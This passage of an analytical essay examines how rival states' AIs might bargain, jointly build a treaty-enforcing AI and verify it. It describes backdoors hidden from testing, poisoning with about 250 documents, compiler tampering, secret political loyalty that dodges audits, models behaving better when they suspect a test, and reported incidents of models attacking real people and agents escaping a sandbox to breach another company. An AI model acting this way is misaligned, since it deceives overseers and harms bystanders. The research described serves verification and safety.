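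Rivals might instead agree on what happens if their talks fail. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026, includes the idea of a simulated war. The AIs bargain as they otherwise would, but if they reach no agreement, they honour the simulation's result instead of fighting. In the 100-unit example, A would take everything with probability 0.6, so A would expect 60 and B 40, with nothing destroyed. This would avoid the need for a common standard of fairness, but the rivals would have to find a way to make the loser give up everything.

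*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies programs that can renegotiate. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player does best to submit a program that guarantees that player at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the 4–1 game, these minimum payoffs would be 2 for one player and 1 for the other, instead of nothing for both.

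### Is bargaining or enforcement the harder part?

In the 2019 discussion where Dai described settling a war by rolling a die, Slepnev argued that people cooperate less because they have to decide how to share the benefits, and that AIs would face the same obstacle. When Dai asked for examples, Slepnev gave two children fighting over a toy, a married couple arguing about the dishes, and war.

Dai thought a lack of enforcement usually did more damage than poor bargaining, and gave large companies and academia as examples. Universities can easily enforce a deal that rewards researchers for publishing papers, but not one that rewards work on the most important problems. Researchers therefore chase publications, and better bargaining would not change that.

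Slepnev then conceded that if two sides go to war only because they disagree about who would win, AIs that estimate the odds better should reach agreement more often. Dai replied with the example of the die, in which both countries know the odds exactly and still fight. Dai expected AIs to be better bargainers than people, but thought simpler enforcement would probably be enough to make cooperation much easier.

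Dai's examples are convincing about the present, when enforcement is scarce, but they don't show that bargaining would stay manageable once enforcement was perfect. There is reason to expect it to become harder. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that nearly every attempt at cooperation between states begins with bargaining over terms and then turns to enforcing them. When states expect to deal with each other for a long time, agreements are easier to enforce, but the states have more reason to hold out for better terms because they will live with them for longer.

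Suppose the payoffs in the 100-unit example are yearly incomes, the alternative to a deal is a costly stand-off, and A values next year's income at nine-tenths of this year's. If A holds out for a year, it gives up its gain of 10 for that year. If the deal would last only until the end of next year, holding out is worthwhile only if it wins A more than about 11 extra units. If the deal would last for ever, slightly more than 1 extra unit a year is enough. Fearon suggested that this kind of hard bargaining might help explain the arms competition of the early Cold War. An AI that could enforce an agreement permanently would give both sides the strongest reason to hold out.

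### Who gets a seat

If there are more than two parties, they must also decide who takes part. Nash's conditions extend to any number of players, but according to Rasmusen, economists have no standard model of how several self-interested players would reach such a bargain.

Suppose 20 of the 100 units belong to C, who cannot defend them. If A and B bargain alone, they still split everything 60–40 and C gets nothing. If C joined the bargaining and could veto the deal, the Nash solution would divide the 20 units saved by avoiding war equally among the three, giving A about 56.7, B 36.7 and C 6.7. A and B would each lose about 3.3 by admitting C, so they have no reason to do so unless they care about C or need its consent.

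A party could also gain by splitting into several parties. If A split into two parties that each expected 25 from a war, they would get two of the three equal shares of the gain. Together they would have about 63.3 and B would have 36.7, although the expected outcome of the war would be the same. An AI that can copy itself could do this easily, so the parties would have to agree on who counts as a separate party before they applied any rule.

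The compromise reflects outsiders' interests only to the extent that the parties care about them. If neither A nor B cares what happens to C, a compromise agent that serves both perfectly will give C's interests no weight. One participant in the 2019 discussion compared humans among competing AIs to the peoples of Africa, whose land the European powers divided more or less peacefully while constantly fighting each other.

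## How could rivals build an AI together without either one rigging it?

Once the parties agree on terms, someone has to build the AI that will carry them out. If either party builds it alone, the other will suspect that the builder has secretly rigged it in its own favor. A neutral builder may be no safer. During the Cold War, many governments bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland. According to the *Washington Post*'s *The intelligence coup of the century* (2020), the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the company and rigged the machines so they could read the messages.

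### Building under mutual watch

Tim Freeman, who like Dai wrote on the SL4 mailing list, proposed a way for one AI to prove to a rival what code it runs. Because an existing AI could display one program and run another, Freeman suggested that it agree to be replaced. Both sides watch a new machine being built and confirm that it runs the agreed code. The old AI then gives the new one everything it controls and shuts down. The rival doesn't need to know what code the old AI ran, because the old AI no longer controls anything.

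Dai noticed in 2009 that the same process would produce a merger if B's AI also handed over its resources and shut down. This process, called secure joint construction, has four steps.

1. The two AIs, or their principals, exchange proposals until they agree on a design.
2. They build the new AI together, and each side monitors the work to confirm that the result matches the design.
3. Each side transfers its resources to the new AI.
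4. The original AIs shut down.

Slepnev asked for a version precise enough to program. Dai replied with a game, much like the merger game described earlier, in which a construction service builds the joint machine from programs the players submit. Dai assumed this service was honest, and acknowledged assuming that the necessary technology exists.

Dai expected that checking a new AI during construction would be much easier than proving what an existing AI is running. That is plausible for a program that people write line by line. But with a neural network, developers write only the training software and choose the data, and the training process sets the weights. Observers can confirm that each step followed the plan and still not know what the network has learned. Determining the aims of a finished AI is a separate problem, so the parties need as much assurance as possible from the construction.

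### Who hands over first?

The third step is risky for whichever side moves first. If A transfers its resources and shuts down its AI, B could keep its own AI running and exploit A's weakness. A reader of Dai's proposal compared the problem to two people on the telephone who agree to hang up on the count of three.

Dai again proposed a fallback. If only one side has transferred its resources, the new AI acts exactly as that side's old AI would have, and it follows the joint plan only after both sides have transferred theirs. A then loses nothing by going first, because the new AI defends A's interests just as well as the old one did.

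This works only if the new AI can verify that a transfer is complete. B could hand over 95 per cent of its computers and hide the rest. Some assets are also hard to hand over. The same reader mentioned privileges and obligations involving outsiders, which for a state might include its alliances.

Another suggestion was to transfer resources gradually. If each side has 100 units and they take turns handing over 5, neither is ever more than 5 units ahead. Dai's reader replied that the side that moves first still risks those 5 units, and that any method that removed this risk would also make a single large transfer safe. Rival states may still find a small risk at each step much easier to accept than one large risk.

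### Two fictional treaties

The two most detailed accounts of such a handover are works of fiction, written to explore how a race to build superintelligence might end. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has two endings, and both include a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1.

In the first ending, the United States and China have built up huge arsenals under their AIs' direction. The AIs propose replacing themselves with a common successor that would promote the flourishing of both countries. They design this successor, Consensus-1, and its hardware together, and each country replaces its old AI under international monitoring. But both original AIs are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Consensus-1 is a genuine compromise between the two AIs' goals, which include neither country's interests, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

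In the second ending, the American AI is loyal to its overseers, but the Chinese AI is not. The two AIs secretly agree on how to divide the resources of space, and they draft a peace treaty for the public. Consensus-1 enforces both agreements, and no later order or retraining can override that duty. Factories switch to making tamper-evident chips that can run only AIs that comply with the treaty. The two countries replace their old chips with these in stages, finishing at about the same time, and they can replace the most important ones first.

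Replacing chips in stages addresses the problem of who goes first. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered a country that breaks the treaty after replacing 30 per cent of its chips. It would have to fight the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure that now obeys the treaty, as well as all of its rival's infrastructure. If each country started with 100 units of strength, the defector would have 70 units against 130.

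This works less well if one country is much stronger. In the second ending, the leading American project has five times as much computing power as its Chinese rival. The table uses computing power as a rough measure of military strength and shows how much strength A would have left, and how much it would face, if it defected.

| Share of A's chips replaced | Equal strength: A keeps / A faces | A five times as strong: A keeps / A faces |
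|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 / 110 | 450 / 150 |
| 30% | 70 / 130 | 350 / 250 |
| 50% | 50 / 150 | 250 / 350 |

If A starts with 500 units and B with 100, A has the advantage until it has replaced 40 per cent of its chips. B would therefore want A to replace that share before B started. A could accept this because its remaining 300 units would still be three times B's strength.

That conclusion depends on Consensus-1 being honest. If B had rigged it, each chip that A replaced would come under B's control, and the second number in each pair would be the force that B could turn against A. By the end, A would have nothing left to fight with. Replacing the chips in stages protects a country from a rival that changes its mind, but not from one that rigged the new AI from the start.

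Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that nobody could build Consensus-1 today. They expect it to become easy once developers can reliably give a superintelligence the goals they choose, since a method that makes an AI follow a company's written rules should also make it follow a treaty. But each side would need to know that its rival had used the method honestly. In the second ending, American officials warn China that its AI is probably misaligned and supply tests. The Chinese have older AI models build and run these tests, and the results are reassuring. The Americans then ask how long the suspect AI has been in charge of security at the data centres where the tests ran, implying that it could have tampered with the results.

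A later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), has three AIs. Deep-2, which is Chinese, and Agent-4, which has escaped from an American company, are misaligned. Elara-3 serves the United States. Deep-2 gets half of space, and Agent-4 and Elara-3 get a quarter each. The misaligned pair get more than their strength justifies because Elara-3 is more anxious to avoid war. The three AIs design a new Consensus-1 to enforce this division, along with a public arms-control treaty.

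In this version, making enough treaty-only chips takes nearly a year. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips to prevent training. Intelligence agencies try to keep undeclared chips below 5 per cent of the total. Once governments install devices that let auditors confirm that servers are not training AI, they can lift the cable restrictions and gradually bring the data centres back online. The treaty could collapse at any time before the new chips are in place. Even afterwards, the AIs are not completely sure that they gave Consensus-1 the agreed goals.

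Existing proposals for trustworthy hardware are more modest. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes adding a mechanism to AI chips that would check compliance with an agreement, with a fully open design that every party could audit. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a monitoring system that could be fitted to existing hardware, so the parties wouldn't have to wait for new chips. Neither system would show that nobody had tampered with the AI running on the chips.

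### Tools that hide their own tampering

Even if A and B agree on every line of the new AI's training software, the programs that turn that code into something a computer can run may be rigged.

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how a program can be rigged without leaving a trace in its source code. A compiler translates the source code people write into instructions for a machine. Thompson's rigged compiler detected when it was translating the Unix login program and added a secret password that let him in. It also detected when it was translating a new version of the compiler itself and added both tricks to that version. Thompson could then delete the tricks from the compiler's source code. Anyone who read the code would find nothing wrong, but translating it with the existing compiler would produce another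 rigged one.

Rivals can defend themselves by using tools from independent sources. David Wheeler (2005) proposed a test in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Suppose A supplies a compiler as both source code and a finished program. B translates the source code with B's own compiler, producing a second version of A's compiler. This version should behave like A's finished program, though its machine instructions differ. B then uses it to translate the same source code again. If A's finished program came from that source code, the result should match it bit for bit. A trick present only in A's finished program would cause a mismatch.

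The test could still miss a trick if B's compiler contained it too. Rivals have little reason to plant the same trick, so the test suits them well. It would be less reassuring if misaligned AIs had written both compilers and were cooperating, as the AIs do in *AI 2027*. A match also proves only that the program corresponds to its source code. The source code may have flaws, and so may the chips that run both compilers. Independent compilers are fairly easy to find, but very few companies can make the most advanced chips.

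### Backdoors that testing cannot find

The parties could also test the finished AI, but there is a mathematical limit on how well tests can detect a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on a secret trigger. For example, an enforcer AI might report every breach of the treaty except those that A marks in a certain way.

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that testers cannot feasibly detect just by running the model. Even if the testers had a version without the backdoor for comparison, they could not feasibly find an input on which the two gave different answers. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

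An inspector who can read the whole network might still notice this kind of backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues designed another that stays hidden even from someone who has the complete network and its training data. They proved this only for certain simple kinds of network, so some backdoors in large language models may be detectable. But their result for testing alone is broad enough to rule out an arrangement in which A builds the AI in private and B tests it before signing.

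Developers can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how, but its guarantees apply only to tasks with a simple mathematical structure. Deciding whether a state has broken a treaty is unlikely to be such a task.

Training a network begins with random numbers, and the backdoor that survives full inspection depends entirely on how the trainer chooses them. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a trainer could therefore follow the agreed procedure exactly, on the agreed data, and still plant the backdoor. To prevent this, they suggest that the inspector supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them together.

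Two rivals could generate a random number together by each choosing a number and adding the two, as in the lottery for an indivisible prize. So that neither can wait to see the other's number before choosing, each first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its own, a short code that does not reveal the number but would expose any later change to it. Both then reveal their numbers. A side that dislikes the total could still refuse to reveal its number and demand another draw, so the agreement should treat a refusal as a breach. With this safeguard, the total is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random. Neither side can then use the random number to hide a backdoor, but either could still hide one in the training data.

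### Data that passes inspection

A large model learns from far more text than people could ever read, and someone may be able to rig it by tampering with very little of that text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a simple backdoor in models of different sizes. About 250 poisoned documents were enough, even for a model more than twenty times as large as the smallest and trained on far more data.

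Reading a sample of the data would therefore offer little protection. Suppose A and B assemble a billion documents, and A has tampered with 250 of them. If B's experts read a million at random, each tampered document has a one in a thousand chance of being in the sample. The experts would have about a 22 per cent chance (1 − 0.999<sup>250</sup>) of seeing even one, and they would still have to recognise it.

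Automatic screening can cover every document, but it works less well against someone who can test documents against it beforehand. If both sides agreed on the screen in advance, A could rewrite its tampered documents until they passed. Each side could make this harder by keeping part of its screening secret.

The parties would have to examine the final mixture of training data and the model it produces, and neither should be able to add anything afterwards. Screening each side's contribution separately would not be enough, because the new AI would learn from the whole mixture.

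### Repeating the training

Even if both sides approve the training data, they still need to know that the new AI was trained on that data and nothing else. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) called evidence of this a "proof of training data" and developed ways to check it.

The developer commits in advance to the random numbers that training will use, and saves copies of the model weights at intervals. It then gives the inspector these copies, the training code and all the data in the order in which the model received it. The inspector can take one saved copy, rerun the training from there to the next copy, and compare the results. Another check takes less computation. A model predicts text unusually well for a while after training on it, so if the developer lists text that the model never received, the inspector will not find this improvement.

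These checks caught a wide range of attempts to cheat, but small changes are harder to catch. If the record has 1,000 stretches and the inspector repeats 50 at random, the inspector has a 95 per cent chance of missing a single altered stretch. Two great powers would have the resources to repeat them all. A and B might each run the entire training in their own data centres and compare the final weights, which would roughly double the computation.

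The comparison is complicated because computers round numbers as they calculate. On an ordinary computer, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 can give either 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which two it adds first. AI chips may add the same numbers in different orders, and over millions of steps the tiny differences can produce noticeably different weights. If the inspector allows for such differences, a cheat has some room to hide changes. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) removed the differences by calculating more precisely than necessary and recording how to round borderline results. They got identical weights on three types of chip. But the largest model they tested had 117 million weights, and leading models are thousands of times larger.

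Exact repetition would show that nobody had departed from the agreed recipe, but not that the recipe is safe. If the approved data contains a backdoor, both copies will have it. Each side would also have its own copy of a powerful AI, which it might later retrain to serve itself. The parties could destroy the copies after comparing them, but each would then have to confirm that its rival had not kept one.

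### Split and choose

Physical equipment allows another kind of check. When two children share a cake, one can cut it and the other choose a piece, which gives the first a reason to cut fairly. A could make ten copies of a device, and B could pick one at random to use and take the other nine apart. If A rigs one copy, there is a one in ten chance that B uses it instead of taking it apart. If A rigs more than one, B is certain to take a rigged copy apart. With 100 copies, A's best chance of getting away with it falls to 1 per cent.

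This could help with the chips for a jointly built AI, as long as B can recognise a rigged one. An advanced chip has billions of parts, and taking it apart usually destroys it. The method doesn't help with the AI itself, because all copies of a model have the same weights. If one has a backdoor, they all do, and B may not recognise it.

A participant on LessWrong suggested combining split and choose with a timing test to show that a rival has installed the agreed system. B writes a puzzle program that takes 10 seconds on the agreed chip and would take at least 20 seconds on any machine imitating it. If A's chip returns the right answer after 10.5 seconds, the chip is probably genuine. B could be wrong if A has secretly built a faster imitation.

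The closest real precedent for secure joint construction is much simpler than an AI. In 2007 Britain and Norway began to study how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that another country was dismantling a warhead. A warhead's radiation can reveal secrets about its design, so the inspectors cannot see the measurements. But they have no reason to believe the result from a measuring device that the warhead's owner supplies, and the owner has to worry that a device supplied by the inspectors records more than it displays.

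Britain and Norway designed a device together. It measured gamma rays from a sealed container, compared them with agreed criteria and showed only a green or a red light. Both sides knew the whole design, so each could look for hidden functions. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the Norwegians played a country with nuclear weapons and the British played the inspectors. They used radioactive cobalt in place of a warhead, and the prototype worked.

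This showed that a nuclear power and a country without nuclear weapons could design such a device together without sharing weapons secrets, but Britain and Norway are close allies, so it did not show that rivals could do the same. The exercise also did not settle how each side could be sure that a particular device still matched the design after the other side had handled it. In a 2010 working paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, the two governments treated this as a matter for further work.

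The device also had to determine only one thing, and engineers could test it on samples whose contents they already knew. An enforcer AI would have to judge situations its builders had not foreseen, with no list of right answers to check its judgments against.

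## Can an inspector tell what an AI will do?

Suppose B's inspectors can examine A's AI and are sure it is the one A will use. They still have to predict whether it will keep the bargain. They might study the text of a short program, the weights of a neural network, or a record of the AI's behavior in tests.

### Programs, networks and behaviour

An inspector can predict behavior most easily by reading a short program such as CliqueBot, and the results about program equilibrium depend on this kind of reading.

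A neural network is also a program, but people write only a small part of it. That part combines the input with the model's weights, passes on the results and repeats this through many layers. The same code can run a network that keeps treaties and one that breaks them, because the difference lies in the weights. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model that researchers often use for experiments, has about 70 billion weights. An inspector who read one every second would need more than 2,000 years and would find only numbers, with no written rule about cooperation.

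Jonathan Paulson, a participant on LessWrong, objected that having AIs cooperate by reading each other's source code sounded like having people coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. An AI's inspector has more to work with than a blurred brain scan, because the weights are exact and the inspector can copy them, run the copy on any input, or change some numbers to see what happens. But there is still no reliable way to predict behavior from either the weights or a scan. Paulson thought that interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, would have to improve greatly first. Someone replied that sufficiently intelligent AIs would solve this problem. They might, but the owner of the inspected AI would also have intelligent AIs to help hide things.

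Inspectors can learn from an AI's behaviour without understanding its network. If an AI passes 1,000 tests drawn at random from the situations it will face, B can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than three situations per thousand. An AI that failed more often would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every test, because 0.997<sup>1000</sup> is about 0.05. This assumes that the tests are a fair sample, but A might need only one breach, in a crisis unlike anything B thought to test.

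### What Rice's theorem rules out

Even an inspector who can read a program's code faces a mathematical limit. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about what programs do, as opposed to how people write them. If some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has that property.

To see why, suppose someone had a perfect checker for the property "eventually cooperates". They could take any program that does some calculation and add an instruction to cooperate once the calculation ends. The new program would cooperate only if the calculation ends. The checker could therefore tell, for any calculation, whether it will ever end, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

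B can refuse to deal with any program it cannot check, as DupocBot does, so it doesn't need a checker that works on every program. B will turn away some honest programs this way, but if A wants the bargain, it can write one that is easy to check, for instance by limiting how many times each loop can run.

With neural networks, the number of possible inputs is a greater obstacle than Rice's theorem. A language model produces each word in a fixed number of steps, so in principle a checker could try every input. But there are about 10<sup>4,699</sup> possible messages of 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, and no computer could try them all. B could still insist on a network designed to be easy to check, but developers do not currently know how to build one as capable as the leading language models.

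### Searching for hidden aims

Researchers have tested how well inspectors do by hiding something in a model and asking other people to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used to train it, and to conceal that aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim, and three of them found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Those three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only send the model messages (Goyal, Cen and Ho, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026).

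Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with AI investigators instead of people. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, then trained the models not to confess. One behaviour was to slightly favour Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy. The investigator, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table gives the results with some of the tools.

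| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second AI that wrote varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI that wrote varied openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Test conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| A way to push the model's internal signals towards honesty | 22.3% |

Some of these tools made the investigator do worse because it followed false leads. For example, when Sheshadri and colleagues pushed models towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they did not have. Success also depended on how the models were trained. The hardest models to investigate had been trained on examples of their behaviour and then explicitly penalised for confessing. With these models, investigators succeeded in only 22.2 per cent of runs on average, and no tool improved on plain chat by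 more than about two percentage points.

Looking inside the models helped less than the 2025 contest might suggest. On average, five tools that read or altered internal signals raised the success rate from 40 to 47 per cent on the easiest models, but lowered it by almost four points on those with the stronger training against confession. The successful teams in 2025 also had the training data, which may have mattered more than the weights.

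These rates may be too low for a serious inspection, because a state could use a stronger investigator and let it work for much longer. They may also be too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour added in a short burst of extra training may be easier to find than one that develops throughout training. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment does not show how often an investigator would accuse a model that has none. Even when one of an investigator's ten guesses is right, the other nine can be false accusations, and repeated false accusations might end a treaty.

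An AI secretly loyal to one side is closer to what a rival would fear. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to favour a particular politician. When a user showed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even by sabotage or violence, in about 70 per cent of conversations. They gave such encouragement in at most one in 40 other conversations.

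Auditors who could only exchange text with the models tried five methods, with 30 attempts each. They detected nothing unless they knew which politician the model served, even if they knew what kind of user would trigger it. Once they knew the politician, the best method succeeded in 17 per cent of attempts.

B's inspectors would have an advantage, because they would expect a rigged AI to favour A. If each attempt had an independent 17 per cent chance of success, there would be an 84 per cent chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded. But Lamerton and Roger also trained models on data in which only 3 to 12.5 per cent of the examples taught the loyalty. On those models, the best method succeeded in 3 per cent of attempts, even when the auditors knew the politician. Some results were also ambiguous. Given both the politician and the trigger, Petri drew loyal-looking behaviour from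 the smallest rigged model in 40 per cent of conversations, compared with 70 per cent for the same model before it was rigged.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI rate 100 random training conversations for how worrying they were. In every mixture, it picked out examples that taught the loyalty, though less precisely as they became rarer. In the mixture with the fewest such examples, a sample of 100 would contain about three. A sample of that size would almost certainly miss the 250 tampered documents among a billion in the earlier example.

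Inspectors who cannot see inside a model can also be deceived about what it said. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who sometimes answers an auditor's question with the model's response to a different input. Access to the network's internal signals was decisive for detecting this, and more questions or computing power could not replace it. They used small networks that sort inputs into categories, so the result may not carry over to large language models. Access to internal signals also helped when they trained lie detectors for four language models, but more access was not always better against kinds of lie that the detectors had not been trained on.

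### When the AI knows it is being tested

An AI that can recognise a test may behave well during the test and badly elsewhere. Suppose B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that A's AI is treacherous, and that a treacherous AI would cheat in 30 per cent of tests if it thought they were real. After ten clean tests, B can lower its estimate to about 3 per cent, because a treacherous AI would pass all ten only 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or 2.8 per cent, of the time. But if the AI recognises 19 tests in 20 and behaves well in those, it cheats in only 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5 per cent of tests. It would then pass all ten 86 per cent of the time, and B should lower its estimate only to 46 per cent.

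The best current models often suspect that they are in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, examined a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it. In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether its aims are safe. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) lists this among the signs that oversight is becoming more difficult.

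A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. Even if the suspicion made it behave well, this would do no harm if the model had the same suspicion in real use and behaved well there too. So inspectors need to know how much the suspicion changes what the model does.

There is some evidence that a model can behave very differently when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, then added a line telling them that it was part of a benchmark measuring their behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

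Anthropic has used interpretability tools to look for the same effect inside its models. It found that in 43 per cent of its audit conversations with Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice the model made. The figure for three earlier models was between 32 and 36 per cent. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, an outsider cannot correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

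An AI can also become more dangerous when it wrongly believes it is being tested. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Inspectors who interviewed it about its intentions would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models.

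Newer models behaved better in these tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because the models were trained better or because they knew they were being evaluated. The two organisations work together and have no reason to fear each other. Rival states would probably find it harder to agree on what a clean record meant.

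### A friendly reviewer and a hostile inspector

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, has tried to judge from outside whether a company's models are safe. It reviewed a case that Anthropic made in August 2026 in its *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that the company did not know about. It based this on its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, the particular training it had used, and its tests of the finished models. One limitation it listed was that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

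Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the company's safeguards or training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review relied only on the internal version of the company's report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

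This kind of reassurance would not last long in a treaty, because a model's limits protect a rival only until the model's owner builds a stronger one. A rival would also find it hard to accept Anthropic's other grounds. B could repeat the tests on A's finished AI, but it would depend on A's records for the history of earlier models and the details of training. Anthropic also judged the risk of deliberately engineered misalignment to be low, but B could not start from that assumption because it suspects A of engineering misalignment.

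Better access would help B more than it would help anyone B had to convince. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a later study of how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the evaluators had much fuller access and could publish their main conclusions freely. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. If a neutral inspector worked on the same terms, B would have to trust the inspector's judgement without seeing the evidence behind it.

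Owners can limit an inspection in other ways. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Governments with military secrets would probably demand stricter terms.

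A hostile owner could also prepare for the inspection by learning which tests B favours, training its AI until it passes them, and keeping the version that hides best. Further testing would not help against a backdoor of the kind that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points to a similar problem with AI companies that don't want to deceive anyone. It is hard to tell whether training has made a model safe or only taught it to do well on safety benchmarks. In Cotra's view, talk of auditing and verifying is premature because the field has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control.

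An unreliable inspection might still deter cheating. Suppose it would catch a rigged AI 22 per cent of the time, the average for the hardest models in *AuditBench*. A would expect to lose by rigging its AI if the penalty for being caught was more than about 3.5 times the gain from getting away with it, because 0.78 / 0.22 is about 3.5. But AI systems often acquire faults that nobody intended, so A could call the hidden behaviour an accident, and B would have to prove it was deliberate. And if success would put A beyond punishment, as Delaney fears with superintelligence, no penalty would be large enough to deter it.

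### Sending a readable negotiator

The parties could avoid some of these difficulties by letting a readable program make the decision, as the agents running on Kimi K2 did. One participant in a LessWrong discussion argued that rivals do not need to show each other their AIs. Each side could write a separate negotiator program and submit it to a sealed arena, where the programs would examine each other, strike a bargain and reveal only the outcome. Both sides would want their negotiators to be easy to understand, since nobody will cooperate with one they can't predict. The AIs or people behind the negotiators could remain secret, so human governments could use the same method.

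This answers Paulson's objection for the bargaining itself, because B no longer has to understand A's neural network. Rice's theorem is no longer an obstacle either, since each side can write its negotiator in a form the other can check. But if A's negotiator has to decide whether a research project counts as military, it may need a neural network, which B would then have to inspect.

Another participant objected that each AI would send a negotiator that knew nothing of its true goals, win as many concessions as possible, and then ignore the verdict. The first replied that the argument assumed both sides would respect the verdict, and that whether they would was a separate question. The reply is logically fair, but rivals can't use the arena until they have an answer to that question.

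A contract program could be part of the answer if it controlled something valuable. Each side could give it control of the deposit described earlier. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a deposit worth just over 2 is enough only if the program always detects defection. If it detected only one defection in four, and never punished a cooperator by mistake, the deposit would have to be worth more than 8, because a quarter of it must exceed the gain of 2 from defecting.

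The program can take only what the parties have put under its control, and it needs evidence of what they have done. B can read its code and see that it will seize A's deposit when it receives proof of a breach. But that proof depends on sensors, inspectors and records, which A's AI may be able to deceive. If A's AI still runs data centres or weapons that the program does not control, it could also decide that a breach is worth losing the deposit. B would then have to predict what that AI will do, which the readable program was supposed to make unnecessary.

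## How could each side check what the other is running without giving away secrets?

After B has examined one of A's AI systems and is satisfied with it, B still has to establish that A actually runs that system and isn't running another one it hasn't declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the task down further. For declared work, B must confirm that A's computers did what A reports and that the models and data met the agreed rules. To rule out undeclared work, B must account for all the computing in the data centres it knows about and make sure that A has no other data centres.

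Undeclared work is harder to check because B has to establish that there is none. A can show that it has a powerful AI by using it in front of B. Showing that it has none may take a lot of evidence of many kinds, as Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford University.

### What an inspection gives away

A could let B inspect every building and computer, but B would then learn A's secrets. If B copied the model weights, for example, it would have a copy of the AI. This is the transparency–security trade-off, in which a party that reveals more to prove compliance also exposes more of its secrets and weaknesses.

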